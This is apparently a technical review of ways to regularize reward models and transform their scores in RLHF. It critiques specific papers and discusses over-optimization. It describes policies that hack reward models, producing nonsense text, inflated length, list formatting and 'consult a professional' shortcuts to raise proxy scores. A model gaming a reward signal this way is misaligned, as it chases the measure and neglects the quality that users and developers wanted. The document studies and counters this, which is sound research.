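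In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how one such penalty affects reward models and the policies trained against them. The penalized models ranked unfamiliar responses somewhat better and produced policies that wrote much shorter answers. The researchers attribute these benefits to restraining extreme scores, but the penalty as printed in the paper acts only on the average score, so it cannot directly restrain extreme ones.

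### Long hidden states and large scores

A response's score depends on the last layer's weights w and the network's internal representation h, also called the hidden state:

score = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ,

where ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them.

Hong and colleagues started w from random numbers with variance 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of entries, so its length was very close to 1. In a model with 2,048 entries, one pass through the training data could change that length by about 5% at most. The pass takes 400 steps, since there are 51,200 training pairs in batches of 128. At the learning rate for the smallest models, the Adam optimizer would move each entry by at most about 0.001 over those steps, and the typical starting size of an entry is 0.022.

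Wider score gaps must therefore come mainly from the hidden states. The gradient of the ordinary loss pushes the preferred response's hidden state along w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. This improves the angles at first, but it also lengthens both vectors once they point the right way. The process can reinforce itself, because doubling the length of every hidden state doubles the distance between the preferred and rejected ones, and Xie and colleagues showed that the gradient for w grows with that distance.

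Differences in hidden-state length can put responses in the wrong order. If two responses have hidden states of length 100, with cosines to w of 0.025 and 0.020, they score 2.5 and 2.0 at ‖w‖ = 1. If the second hidden state had length 150 instead, its response would score 3.0 and rank first, although its cosine is still lower. Best-of-N would then select it, so this kind of error affects even optimizers that ignore score scale.

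Hong and colleagues consider this dispersion of lengths the main cause of over-optimization, their term for a reward model becoming more accurate on familiar data while getting worse on unfamiliar prompts or responses. This is closer to overfitting than to a fall in gold reward during policy training.

### The sum-to-zero penalty and its rivals

The proposed method is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. It adds

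λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Hong and colleagues compared it with the ordinary loss and three alternatives:

- The hinge loss stops widening a pair's gap once it reaches a threshold.
- Score normalization removes the length of the hidden state from the score, leaving the angle to determine it.
- A margin-boosting loss adds terms that push preferred scores up and rejected scores down separately. Hong and colleagues expected it to make the lengths more uneven.

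They trained Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using four random seeds and λ = 0.001. ArmoRM served as the gold model and labelled two responses to each training prompt. The tests varied whether the prompts and the models that wrote the responses were familiar:

| Test | Prompts | Models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Same as in training | Same as in training |
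| Prompt-disjoint | New | Same as in training |
| Response-disjoint | Same as in training | New |
| Mutual-disjoint | New | New |

The new responses came from Gemma 2, OLMo 2, SmolLM2 and Mistral models. Every test except the in-domain one uses Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. These are the results when both the prompts and the response models were new.

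| Loss | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| Normalized scores | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| Margin-boosting | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.556 |
| Sum-to-zero | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.611 |

The sum-to-zero penalty matched or beat every other loss. It barely improved on the ordinary loss for Qwen 1.5B. The largest improvement was for Qwen 3B, which ordered 80.5% of pairs correctly with the penalty and 79.4% with the ordinary loss. In-domain accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, so the gain came from better generalization.

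For Qwen 3B trained with the ordinary loss, τ fell from 0.705 on new prompts with familiar response models to 0.587 when the response models were also new. The penalty recovered only about 0.02 of that 0.118 drop.

Results from the competing methods give mixed support to the explanation based on hidden-state length. The margin-boosting loss did worse than the ordinary loss in every test, as Hong and colleagues predicted. But removing length from the score did worst of all, although it should have prevented this problem entirely. Hong and colleagues conclude that length carries useful information and needs gentle regularization rather than removal. That is possible, but if so, uneven lengths are not simply an error for training to remove.

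### Policies trained on the penalized models

Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with RLOO against two of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, one ordinary and one with the penalty. Both runs used β = 0.05, two responses per prompt and five passes through the prompts. They again used ArmoRM as the gold reward model.

Both proxy rewards kept rising. In the second half of training, the gold reward levelled off with the ordinary reward model but continued to rise with the penalized one. Early progress against the ordinary model came with a jump in KL divergence to about 7.5 nats, whereas the penalized model's scores rose more steadily as KL divergence increased.

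The penalty clearly lowered the offset. During training, the policy's average score rose from about 1 to 3 under the ordinary model and from about −0.75 to 1 under the penalized one. This shift by itself could not have helped the policy, because a constant added to every score cancels out in RLOO. Any benefit must have come from changes in the gaps between scores.

This is the study's most direct evidence about exploitability, but the researchers plotted gold reward against training time, not KL divergence. The run with the ordinary reward model reached a somewhat larger KL divergence, so part of the difference in gold reward could come from how far each policy had moved. Gold reward also levelled off rather than falling, so the charts do not show that the penalty delayed a peak.

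### Hard pairs, easy pairs and shorter answers

In a larger test, Hong and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward models on Skywork's preference data and evaluated them on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. The longer or more elaborately formatted response is correct in easy pairs and incorrect in hard pairs.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
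|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

A stronger penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones by nearly as much, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The reward model seems to have relied less on style, which lowers accuracy when style happens to favor the right answer. This trade-off may still be worthwhile for policy training, because a policy can easily add length and formatting. Hong and colleagues cite RM-Bench's finding that accuracy on hard pairs correlates best with the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs barely correlates with it.

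For λ = 0, Hong and colleagues used Skywork's public reward model instead of training their own, so other differences in training could explain some of its results. The trend from λ = 0.0001 to λ = 0.01 is stronger evidence because they trained those models themselves.

The same caution applies to their measurement of effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a set of hidden states occupies. Effective rank rose from 23.3 on the training data to 33.8 on RM-Bench for Skywork's model, but was nearly the same on both for the penalized model (33.5 and 33.6). Hong and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that Skywork's model had overfitted to a narrow set of features.

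They chose the model with λ = 0.001 to train another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. They evaluated the policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers. The win rate is adjusted for length.

| Policy | Average length (characters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Skywork's reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
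| Penalized reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract reports a 7% increase in win rate and a 40% reduction in length. The 7% is a relative increase, equal to 0.61 percentage points, and the 40% is the reduction from the policy before reinforcement learning to the final policy. A win rate near 9% on 805 prompts is uncertain by about one percentage point, so the two trained policies may be equally good.

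The difference in length is much too large to be chance, and it seems to arise because the two reward models give higher scores to different kinds of answers, not because optimization was weaker. The policy's average scores ranged from about −11 to −5 under Skywork's model and from −1 to 1 under the penalized one. Since both runs used β = 0.05, the narrower range should have kept the policy trained on the penalized model closer to its starting point. But that policy ended far from its original length, while the other hardly changed.

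### The printed penalty doesn't single out outliers

Hong and colleagues say that the penalty restrains scores of unusually large size. The formula doesn't do this. If a batch contains M scores with average r̄, the derivative of λ · r̄² with respect to any one score is

2λ · r̄ / M.

This gradient is the same for every response in the batch. The paper's formula instead makes the gradient for each response proportional to that response's own score, as an L2 penalty of λ times the average squared score would. For a response with score r in a batch of M responses, the derivative of that penalty is 2λr/M.

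The following example uses a batch of four scores with an average of 2.

| Score | Gradient of the squared average | Gradient of the average square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | λ | 5λ |
| 1 | λ | 0.5λ |
| −1 | λ | −0.5λ |
| −2 | λ | −λ |

Because training moves scores against the gradient, the printed penalty pushes all four down equally, including the two already below zero. If they reach 8, −1, −3 and −4, their average is zero and the penalty vanishes, even though one response still scores far above the others. The L2 penalty would continue to push that response's score down hardest.

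The abstract of the published version of *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, by Hong and colleagues, again describes a constraint on the sum of each batch's scores. The paper's lay summary says that balancing scores around zero prevents extreme scores, which has the same difficulty. The printed loss and its gradient disagree, so it is unclear which penalty produced the results.

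If the code used an L2 penalty, the explanation is plausible, but the results are evidence for L2 regularization rather than for a sum-to-zero constraint. Even then, the penalty would have little effect on ordinary gaps at λ = 0.001. At a gap of 2, the ordinary loss pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.12, while the L2 penalty pulls them together with a gradient of 0.001. The penalty could move the offset much more easily, because the ordinary loss doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount.

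If the code used the printed formula, any improvement in ranking must be indirect. The average score equals w multiplied by the average hidden state, so the penalty discourages w from pointing along that average. Suppose all hidden states share a large component whose size varies between responses. An ordinary reward model could raise or lower scores according to that size. The penalty would reduce this effect and might leave the model more dependent on other differences between responses. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how a penalty that ignores outliers could still improve ranking.

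Whichever account is right, the better rankings of unfamiliar responses and the trend on RM-Bench are evidence that the regularization changed what the reward models learned. They do not show that the improvement came from limiting extreme scores.

### Centring each pair

An older penalty, from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), is meant only to make the scores of several reward models comparable, so that they can be combined by taking their minimum or median. Under the ordinary loss, each model can add a different constant to its scores for every prompt, which makes such combinations meaningless.

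For example, suppose one reward model scores two responses 11 and 9, while another scores them 1 and 3. Taking the minimum gives 1 and 3, so the second model decides the ranking because its offset is lower. Centring each model's scores gives 1 and −1 for the first model and −1 and 1 for the second. The minimum is then −1 for both responses, which reflects the disagreement.

To remove the arbitrary constants, Eisenstein and colleagues penalize

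η · (preferred score + rejected score)²,

where η is a small positive number. (The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the sums away from zero. The surrounding text makes the intended direction clear.)

This penalty does not limit the gap between a pair's two scores. If the scores have average m and gap g, they are m + g/2 and m − g/2, so their sum, which determines the penalty, is 2m regardless of g. For example, the penalty is zero for scores of 50 and −50 but positive for scores of 2 and 1.

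With a batch of one pair, Hong and colleagues' printed penalty is the same apart from a factor of 4. In larger batches, it acts much less on individual prompts, because positive pair averages can cancel negative ones. Averaged over random batches of N pairs, it equals λ times

(overall average)² + (variance of the pair averages) / N.

With 128 pairs in a batch, the weight on differences between prompts is only 1/128 of the weight on the overall average.

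Training libraries offer a per-pair centring penalty. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a guide to its TRL library, recommends a coefficient of 0.01, but TRL leaves the penalty off by default. EasyDeL, another training library, sets the coefficient to 0.1 by default, so developers who keep the standard settings use the penalty even if they don't need it.

*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tested penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.1, found no improvement, and left the penalty out of its standard recipe. It also tested dividing scores by the logarithm of response length, which brought no improvement either.

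Centring has no direct effect on best-of-N, RLOO or GRPO, which all compare responses to the same prompt. It can matter when code standardizes scores across a batch of different prompts, because it prevents large differences in offset between prompts. Those differences would increase the standard deviation, and dividing by it would then shrink the gaps between responses to the same prompt.

Centring each pair can also introduce ranking errors. Suppose four responses to one prompt deserve scores of 3, 2, −2 and −3, and the dataset compares only the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Centring each pair changes the scores to 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which places the third response above the second. The ordinary loss doesn't penalize this error, because the dataset never compares those two responses. In practice, a small coefficient and the network's generalization from other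 prompts should limit the damage. Centring the whole batch instead would leave these four scores unchanged, because their average is already zero.

### L2 penalties and logarithmic barriers

An L2 penalty does limit the gap. For a pair with average m and gap g, the average squared score is

m² + g²/4.

The penalty therefore pulls both the offset and the gap towards zero. For a pair that annotators always label the same way, the best gap satisfies

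σ(−g) = λ · g/2.

A penalty on score size grows by more with each extra point of gap between scores, whereas label smoothing penalizes each extra point equally. The score-size penalty therefore compresses wide gaps much more than narrow ones.

A logarithmic barrier is more lenient towards moderate scores and stricter towards extreme ones. The developers of InternLM2, a family of language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, used one to hold reward-model scores between −5 and 5. A barrier for this range adds

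−λ · [log(5 + r) + log(5 − r)]

for a response with score r. As the score approaches 5 or −5, the penalty rises without limit. The size of its gradient is 0.08λ at a score of 1, 1.9λ at 4.5 and 9.9λ at 4.9. Near zero, the barrier behaves like an L2 penalty with a coefficient 25 times smaller.

The table gives the best gap for a centred pair under each penalty, averaging the penalty over the pair's two scores.

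| Penalty | Best gap if all annotators agree | Best gap if 70% prefer the first response |
|---|---|---|
| None | No finite value | 0.85 |
| L2, λ = 0.001 | 5.8 | 0.85 |
| L2, λ = 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.83 |
| L2, λ = 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.69 |
| Barrier, λ = 0.02 | 5.7 | 0.85 |

A weak L2 penalty or a barrier can thus stop the growth on unanimous pairs while barely changing calibration on disputed pairs. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 changes it more, reducing the 0.85 gap to 0.66. But the L2 penalty and the barrier can both cause the same ranking error as per-pair centring when the dataset doesn't connect two groups of responses.

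Penalties on score size guarantee nothing about responses outside the training data. A barrier penalty applies only during reward-model training, so the finished network can still give an unfamiliar response a large score, such as 12. Only a bound built into the score, such as a sigmoid, prevents this. With an L2 penalty, the network can also still reward a misleading feature, and in one experiment a reward model with such a penalty failed under PPO.

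The penalties therefore control different properties of the scores on training data:

| Penalty | Offset | Spread within a pair | Extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared average of the batch | Fixes the overall average | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Squared sum of each pair | Fixes the average for each pair | No direct effect | Only if both scores lie far from zero on the same side |
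| L2 | Pulls it towards zero | Reduces it | Pulls harder on larger scores |
| Logarithmic barrier | Pulls it weakly towards zero | Reduces it slightly at first, then strongly | Keeps them inside the range |

### Graded preferences and growing thresholds

Score growth takes a different form when annotators say how strongly they prefer a response. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, avoid choosing a margin for each grade by hand. Their reward model learns thresholds that divide the possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade. If the thresholds for "slightly better" and "better" are 1 and 3, a gap of 2 falls in the "slightly better" interval. The probability that an annotator gives this grade is

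σ(3 − gap) − σ(1 − gap).

For a gap of 2, this is 0.46. If the thresholds stayed at 1 and 3, a gap of 2 would already be the best value, so training would not push it wider, whereas the ordinary loss would.

But training can also move the thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution is best. The table below shows the effect on a pair labelled "slightly better", starting from thresholds of 1 and 3.

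| Multiplier | Probability of the label, original gap 2 | Loss, original gap 2 | Loss, original gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.013 | 5.01 |

As the scale increases, the loss falls for a gap of 2, which is in the correct interval, and rises for a gap of 4, which is in the wrong interval. Mistakes therefore limit the scale, as they do under the ordinary loss.

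To stop the growth, Afsharrad and colleagues add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. They don't penalize the scores, because the thresholds indirectly constrain the scale of the scores. If the thresholds cannot grow, wider gaps between scores push pairs with intermediate grades out of their intervals.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and HelpSteer3, a dataset with seven grades from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Without regularization, the thresholds and the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses kept growing throughout training. With λ = 0.1 or 1, both levelled off. On evaluation data, preferred responses settled at scores between about 0 and 2, and rejected ones between about −1 and −2.

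At λ = 0.1, the thresholds stayed level for long periods and then jumped. Scores were less reliable during these jumps, so the researchers did not select checkpoints from them. In a wider search, values of λ below 0.1 made training unstable, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much.

The regularizer doesn't place a finite limit on every gap. The strongest grade has a lower threshold but no upper one, so with that threshold at ζ, the loss for a "significantly better" pair is

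−log σ(gap − ζ).

This is Meta's margin loss, with the threshold as the margin. The loss for this grade keeps falling as the score gap widens, even if every threshold is fixed. In practice, pairs with weaker grades limit how far the gap grows, because all pairs share one network. That limit may not hold for unfamiliar responses from a policy.

Apple's researchers have used graded labels in a way that gives every grade a finite optimal score gap. Their method, as Afsharrad and colleagues describe it, turns the grades into target probabilities such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, for which the optimal gaps are 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. A developer has to choose these probabilities, whereas the ordinal model learns its thresholds from the data.

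Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with this one and with the two margin losses, using three base models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. The symmetric version of the ordinal model, which uses the same thresholds for "better" and "worse", had the highest average in 7 of the 12 comparisons. With Llama and HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the margin inside the sigmoid. With Mistral and the same data, weighting the loss by preference strength scored 80.0%, compared with 77.9% for the symmetric ordinal model. Each result comes from a single random seed.

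Learning the thresholds together with the scores predicted grades more accurately than fitting thresholds to a finished model. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time. The best of the other reward models, which were frozen before their thresholds were fitted, reached 16.1%. The ordinal model also overfitted considerably, as its exact accuracy on its training pairs was 60.2%.

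The ordinal model's mistakes were much smaller in score points than the ordinary model's. On RewardBench, the ordinary model ordered 433 pairs incorrectly, scoring the worse response higher by 3.8 points on average and by about 20 at most. The ordinal model ordered 282 pairs incorrectly, by 0.5 points on average and never by more than 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that these smaller errors should help reinforcement learning, because large errors can badly mislead a policy.

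The ordinal model ranks better in that it makes fewer errors, but its errors may be smaller partly because its scores are on a smaller scale. Dividing all of the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.5 without correcting the order of any pair. Under a KL penalty, multiplying β by 7.6 would give the same protection. To show that the ordinal model's errors are less harmful than the ordinary model's rescaled errors, the comparison would need to measure errors relative to the score gaps on correctly ordered pairs.

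## Bounding scores before the policy is trained on them

A developer can also leave a finished reward model unchanged and adjust its scores before the policy is trained on them. The training code scores each response, applies a formula to the score, and passes the result to PPO or another optimizer. Unlike a penalty in reward-model training, a formula whose output never exceeds 1 also limits the reward for responses that were not in the reward model's training data.

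### Rescaling and squashing

Some formulas use the running mean μ and standard deviation s of the scores during policy training. Others subtract a reference score r_ref, the reward model's score for another response to the same prompt, such as one from the starting policy. The difference r − r_ref is the centred score.

| Transformation | Formula | Range of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Standardization | (r − μ)/s | No limits |
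| Clipping | r, cut off at μ − s and μ + s | 2s wide, but moves with μ |
| Min-max rescaling | (r − lowest)/(highest − lowest) | 0 to 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | Below 0, with no lower limit |
| Sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | 0 to 1 |

Standardization and min-max rescaling are linear, so at any moment they shrink all score gaps by the same factor. If the scores span 15 points, min-max rescaling divides every gap by 15. When the code subtracts the KL penalty after rescaling, this has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by 15.

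The sigmoid and log-sigmoid are squashing functions, which shrink some gaps between scores far more than others. Take two responses that score 3 and 9 points above the reference. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.953 and 0.9999, so the gap of 6 becomes 0.05. The gap of 1 between the reference and a response one point above it becomes 0.23. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 4, which matches the sigmoid's slope at the reference, would turn the same gaps into 1.5 and 0.25.

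| Centred scores | Original gap | Temperature of 4 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 and −3 | 6 | 1.5 | 5.95 | 0.047 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 and 9 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.048 | 0.047 |

Changing β can cancel a temperature but not a squashing function, so squashing can change a policy's gold reward at a given KL divergence. In the earlier example, the reward model scored a plain answer 0, a better answer 1 and an exploit 4. With the plain answer as the reference, the sigmoid turns these scores into 0.50, 0.73 and 0.98. This reduces the exploit's lead over the better answer from three times the better answer's lead over the plain one to about the same size. The table compares the optimal policies at equal KL.

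| Scores | β | Plain | Better | Exploit | KL | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.532 | 0.145 | 0.323 | 0.91 | −0.178 |
| Sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.437 | 0.298 | 0.265 | 0.91 | 0.032 |

The highest gold reward at any β also rises, from 0.085 to 0.135, so in this example the sigmoid makes the reward model harder to exploit as well as slowing the policy down. But the exploit still ranks first, so a policy trained with a small enough β will end up producing it, and best-of-N will choose it as often as before.

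The benefit depends on the reference score. Below it, the sigmoid curves upwards and exaggerates large leads relative to small ones. If the reference response had scored 4 instead of 0, the exploit's lead over the better answer would be 15 times the better answer's lead over the plain one, a larger ratio than with the original scores. The log-sigmoid is almost straight in that region and would give a ratio of 2.4.

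### Early experience with clipping

Researchers first borrowed these transformations from reinforcement learning in video games, mainly to keep PPO stable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested several of them on 7-billion-parameter policies. Under plain PPO, the policy found response patterns with unusually high scores, and the distribution of scores developed a long tail. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation did not change this. Standardizing the scores and then clipping them to a narrow range made training more stable.

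Looser clipping led to higher scores late in training, but human evaluators did not judge the responses to be better. Even with a tight limit of 0.3 standard deviations, KL divergence and the other warning signs kept rising, so the researchers expected longer training to end in the same collapse. They found a KL penalty critical for longer runs and recommended using it with clipping.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

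Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation from a statement of what the policy should do. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response. The policy should then produce each response y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · P(good)^(1/β).

For any transformed score u, KL-penalized training leads to a policy proportional to π₀(y) · exp(u/β). The two expressions are equal if u = log P(good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, P(good) is σ(r − r_ref), so

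u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. At β = 1, training on the original scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

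Wang and colleagues used reward models with 220 million parameters, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. They trained small PaLM 2 policies with PPO at many values of β and used two larger models to judge the results.

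The transformed scores gave higher win rates than the original ones at every KL divergence, according to both judges. At about the same KL divergence, the policy trained on transformed scores produced fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones. It also made less use of two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Because the comparison is at equal KL, slower optimization cannot explain the improvement. One judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models and may share some of their errors, but the other was a general PaLM 2 model prompted to pick the better response.

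Centring alone did not change the results, as theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring made them worse. Raw scores are not comparable between prompts, so a fixed threshold of zero flattens the wrong scores.

#### Combining two rewards

The log-sigmoid also changes the result of adding two reward models' scores. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their original scores have equal sums, because the second response's high harmlessness score makes up for its poor helpfulness. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that a response beats the reference on both. That probability is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second.

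This changes the ranking, so it also affects best-of-N. Wang and colleagues found that it improved best-of-N results with up to 191 samples. In PPO, its advantage over a weighted sum of the original scores was largest at high KL divergence, where the policy trained on that sum was losing quality.

### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared the main transformations in one setting. They propose two design principles. The transformed reward should have limits, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), follows both by averaging the sigmoid over M reference responses from the starting policy:

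reward = (1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref).

The result estimates the probability that a response beats one from the starting policy, so it is close to IPO's reward. The general objective of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, also given in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, applies any non-decreasing function to that probability. With a single reference response, using the probability unchanged gives PAR, taking its logarithm gives the log-sigmoid, and taking its log-odds recovers the centred score.

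#### The comparison

In the main experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 policy was trained for one pass on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with β = 0.005. The reward model was the same size and ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The comparison also included three methods that change the reward model itself: an L2 penalty; ODIN, which separates length from quality; and WARM, which averages the weights of five reward models. DeepSeek-V3 judged each trained policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the starting policy's, and the win rates below are adjusted for length.

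| Method | Win rate after one pass | Average length | Win rate of best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.00% | 899 | 50.00% |
| Original scores | 0.10% | 2,008 | 70.48% |
| L2-penalized reward model | 0.00% | 1,868 | 69.44% |
| ODIN | 0.00% | 3,672 | 68.96% |
| Standardization | 0.03% | 3,183 | 69.88% |
| Clipping | 0.00% | 3,096 | 70.55% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 1,556 | 72.24% |
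| WARM | 60.67% | 1,073 | 70.03% |
| Min-max rescaling | 66.98% | 1,159 | 68.95% |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1,207 | 69.43% |

By the end of the pass, five of the nine policies had collapsed. When asked for help with slides about chip design, the policy trained on the original scores produced a string of phrases about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and celestial gardens. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the policy trained with PAR scored 5.06 out of 10, compared with 4.56 for the starting policy and 1.93 for the policy trained on the original scores.

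The best checkpoints, however, were similar across methods, with win rates between 69% and 72%, and PAR's was slightly below that of the original scores. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. Its benefit is that quality stays near the peak for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. This is useful because finding the peak requires trustworthy evaluations throughout training. But a reward model that was harder to exploit would normally also allow a higher peak, and PAR didn't produce one in these runs.

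Policies trained on the original, standardized, clipped or log-sigmoid scores began to exploit the reward model when their original score reached about 6, a level that policies trained with PAR or min-max rescaling never reached during the pass. PAR and min-max rescaling therefore seem to have helped by keeping the policy out of the region where the reward model failed. These runs don't show that they made the scores in that region less misleading.

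Penalties that change the ranking of responses did raise the peak in another paper. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a language model searched the policy's responses for suspicious habits during training, and a judge subtracted 0.5 points for each habit a response showed. On a creative writing benchmark, the best checkpoint scored 62.1 with these penalties and 58.9 without them. Such penalties can push an exploit below an honest answer that it had outscored, which no increasing function of the score can do.

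#### Further tests

One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. A sigmoid with no reference did much worse, in line with the results for the log-sigmoid. During a second pass of training, PAR kept its win rate, while min-max rescaling and WARM did not. PAR also kept a high win rate for one pass on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Fu and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and the ceiling on the reward in separate sweeps. With a reward that can vary by at most R, IPO's limit on how far training can multiply the odds between two responses becomes

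e^(R/β).

Halving the ceiling lowers this limit as much as doubling β does. Doubling β also halves the influence of every score gap on the policy, whereas lowering the ceiling by clipping high scores leaves the gaps below it unchanged.

The main comparison uses R = 1 and β = 0.005, which gives an extremely loose limit of e^200. Centred scores of 3 and 9 differ by only 0.047 after bounding, but even that gap would multiply the odds by about 13,000 if training reached its optimum. PAR therefore greatly weakens the incentive to seek extreme scores but doesn't remove it at this β.

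The table compares the methods at the same β, not the same KL divergence. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so PAR restrains the policy at least as much as a β four times as large would with the original scores. Wang and colleagues likewise needed a smaller β with the log-sigmoid to reach the same KL divergence. A run on the original scores with β = 0.02 or more would have been a fairer comparison with PAR than the run at 0.005.

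### Why bounding helps

One explanation is that when scores are unbounded, a policy can always gain by finding a response that the reward model overrates even more. A ceiling means the policy gains almost nothing by raising a score that is already near it, so it does better by improving its weaker responses.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail entirely to stop a policy from exploiting the reward if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² under the starting policy. A new policy that produces such scores with probability 10/t raises the average by about 20 points. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore get a very high average reward while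 behaving almost exactly as before, with no gain in true quality. Bounding the reward prevents this, because a response that appears 1% of the time can then add at most 1% of the range to the average. The bound must apply to each response's score, because rare, extreme scores could still raise the average if a sigmoid were applied only afterward.

Current reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, and most of their tests suggested roughly normal score distributions. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, but the sequences they found were so improbable that using one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. Ordinary overoptimization can still happen without heavy tails. In the three-response example, the exploit scores only 3 points higher than the better answer.

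The other explanation is that bounded scores make PPO's value network, also called the critic, easier to train. The critic learns to predict the reward by reducing its squared error, so an error of 6 points produces a loss of 36, and a few extreme scores can dominate its training. Poor predictions then lead to poor policy updates. Under PAR, the critic's target is a score between 0 and 1, and Fu and colleagues observed that the critic's loss was smaller and steadier.

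Their theoretical support for this is weaker than their measurements. One theorem limits the variance of the total reward to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which PPO discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.999, that limit is a million. The variance actually can't exceed 0.25, because PAR gives only one score, at the last token, and that score is between 0 and 1. Another theorem shows that using σ(r − r_ref) as the reward gives less noisy updates than using a random reward that is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. This theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than other bounded functions.

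#### Evidence from training without a critic

GRPO has no critic, so it can help separate the two explanations. If extreme scores cause harm mainly through the critic, bounding them should matter much less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues found this with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy. Training on the original scores did not lead to exploitation, and PAR was only slightly better late in training. From results across four base models and several algorithms, they conclude that PAR helps most with methods that use a critic, when the critic's predictions become unstable. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, exploitation also occurred under GRPO, and PAR reduced it.

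*Evolving Penalties* gives further evidence that exploitation doesn't require a critic. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy with a GRPO-style method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In clinical counselling, the proxy reward kept rising while the benchmark rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". These declines are far smaller than Gemma's drop from 70% to 0.1% under PPO.

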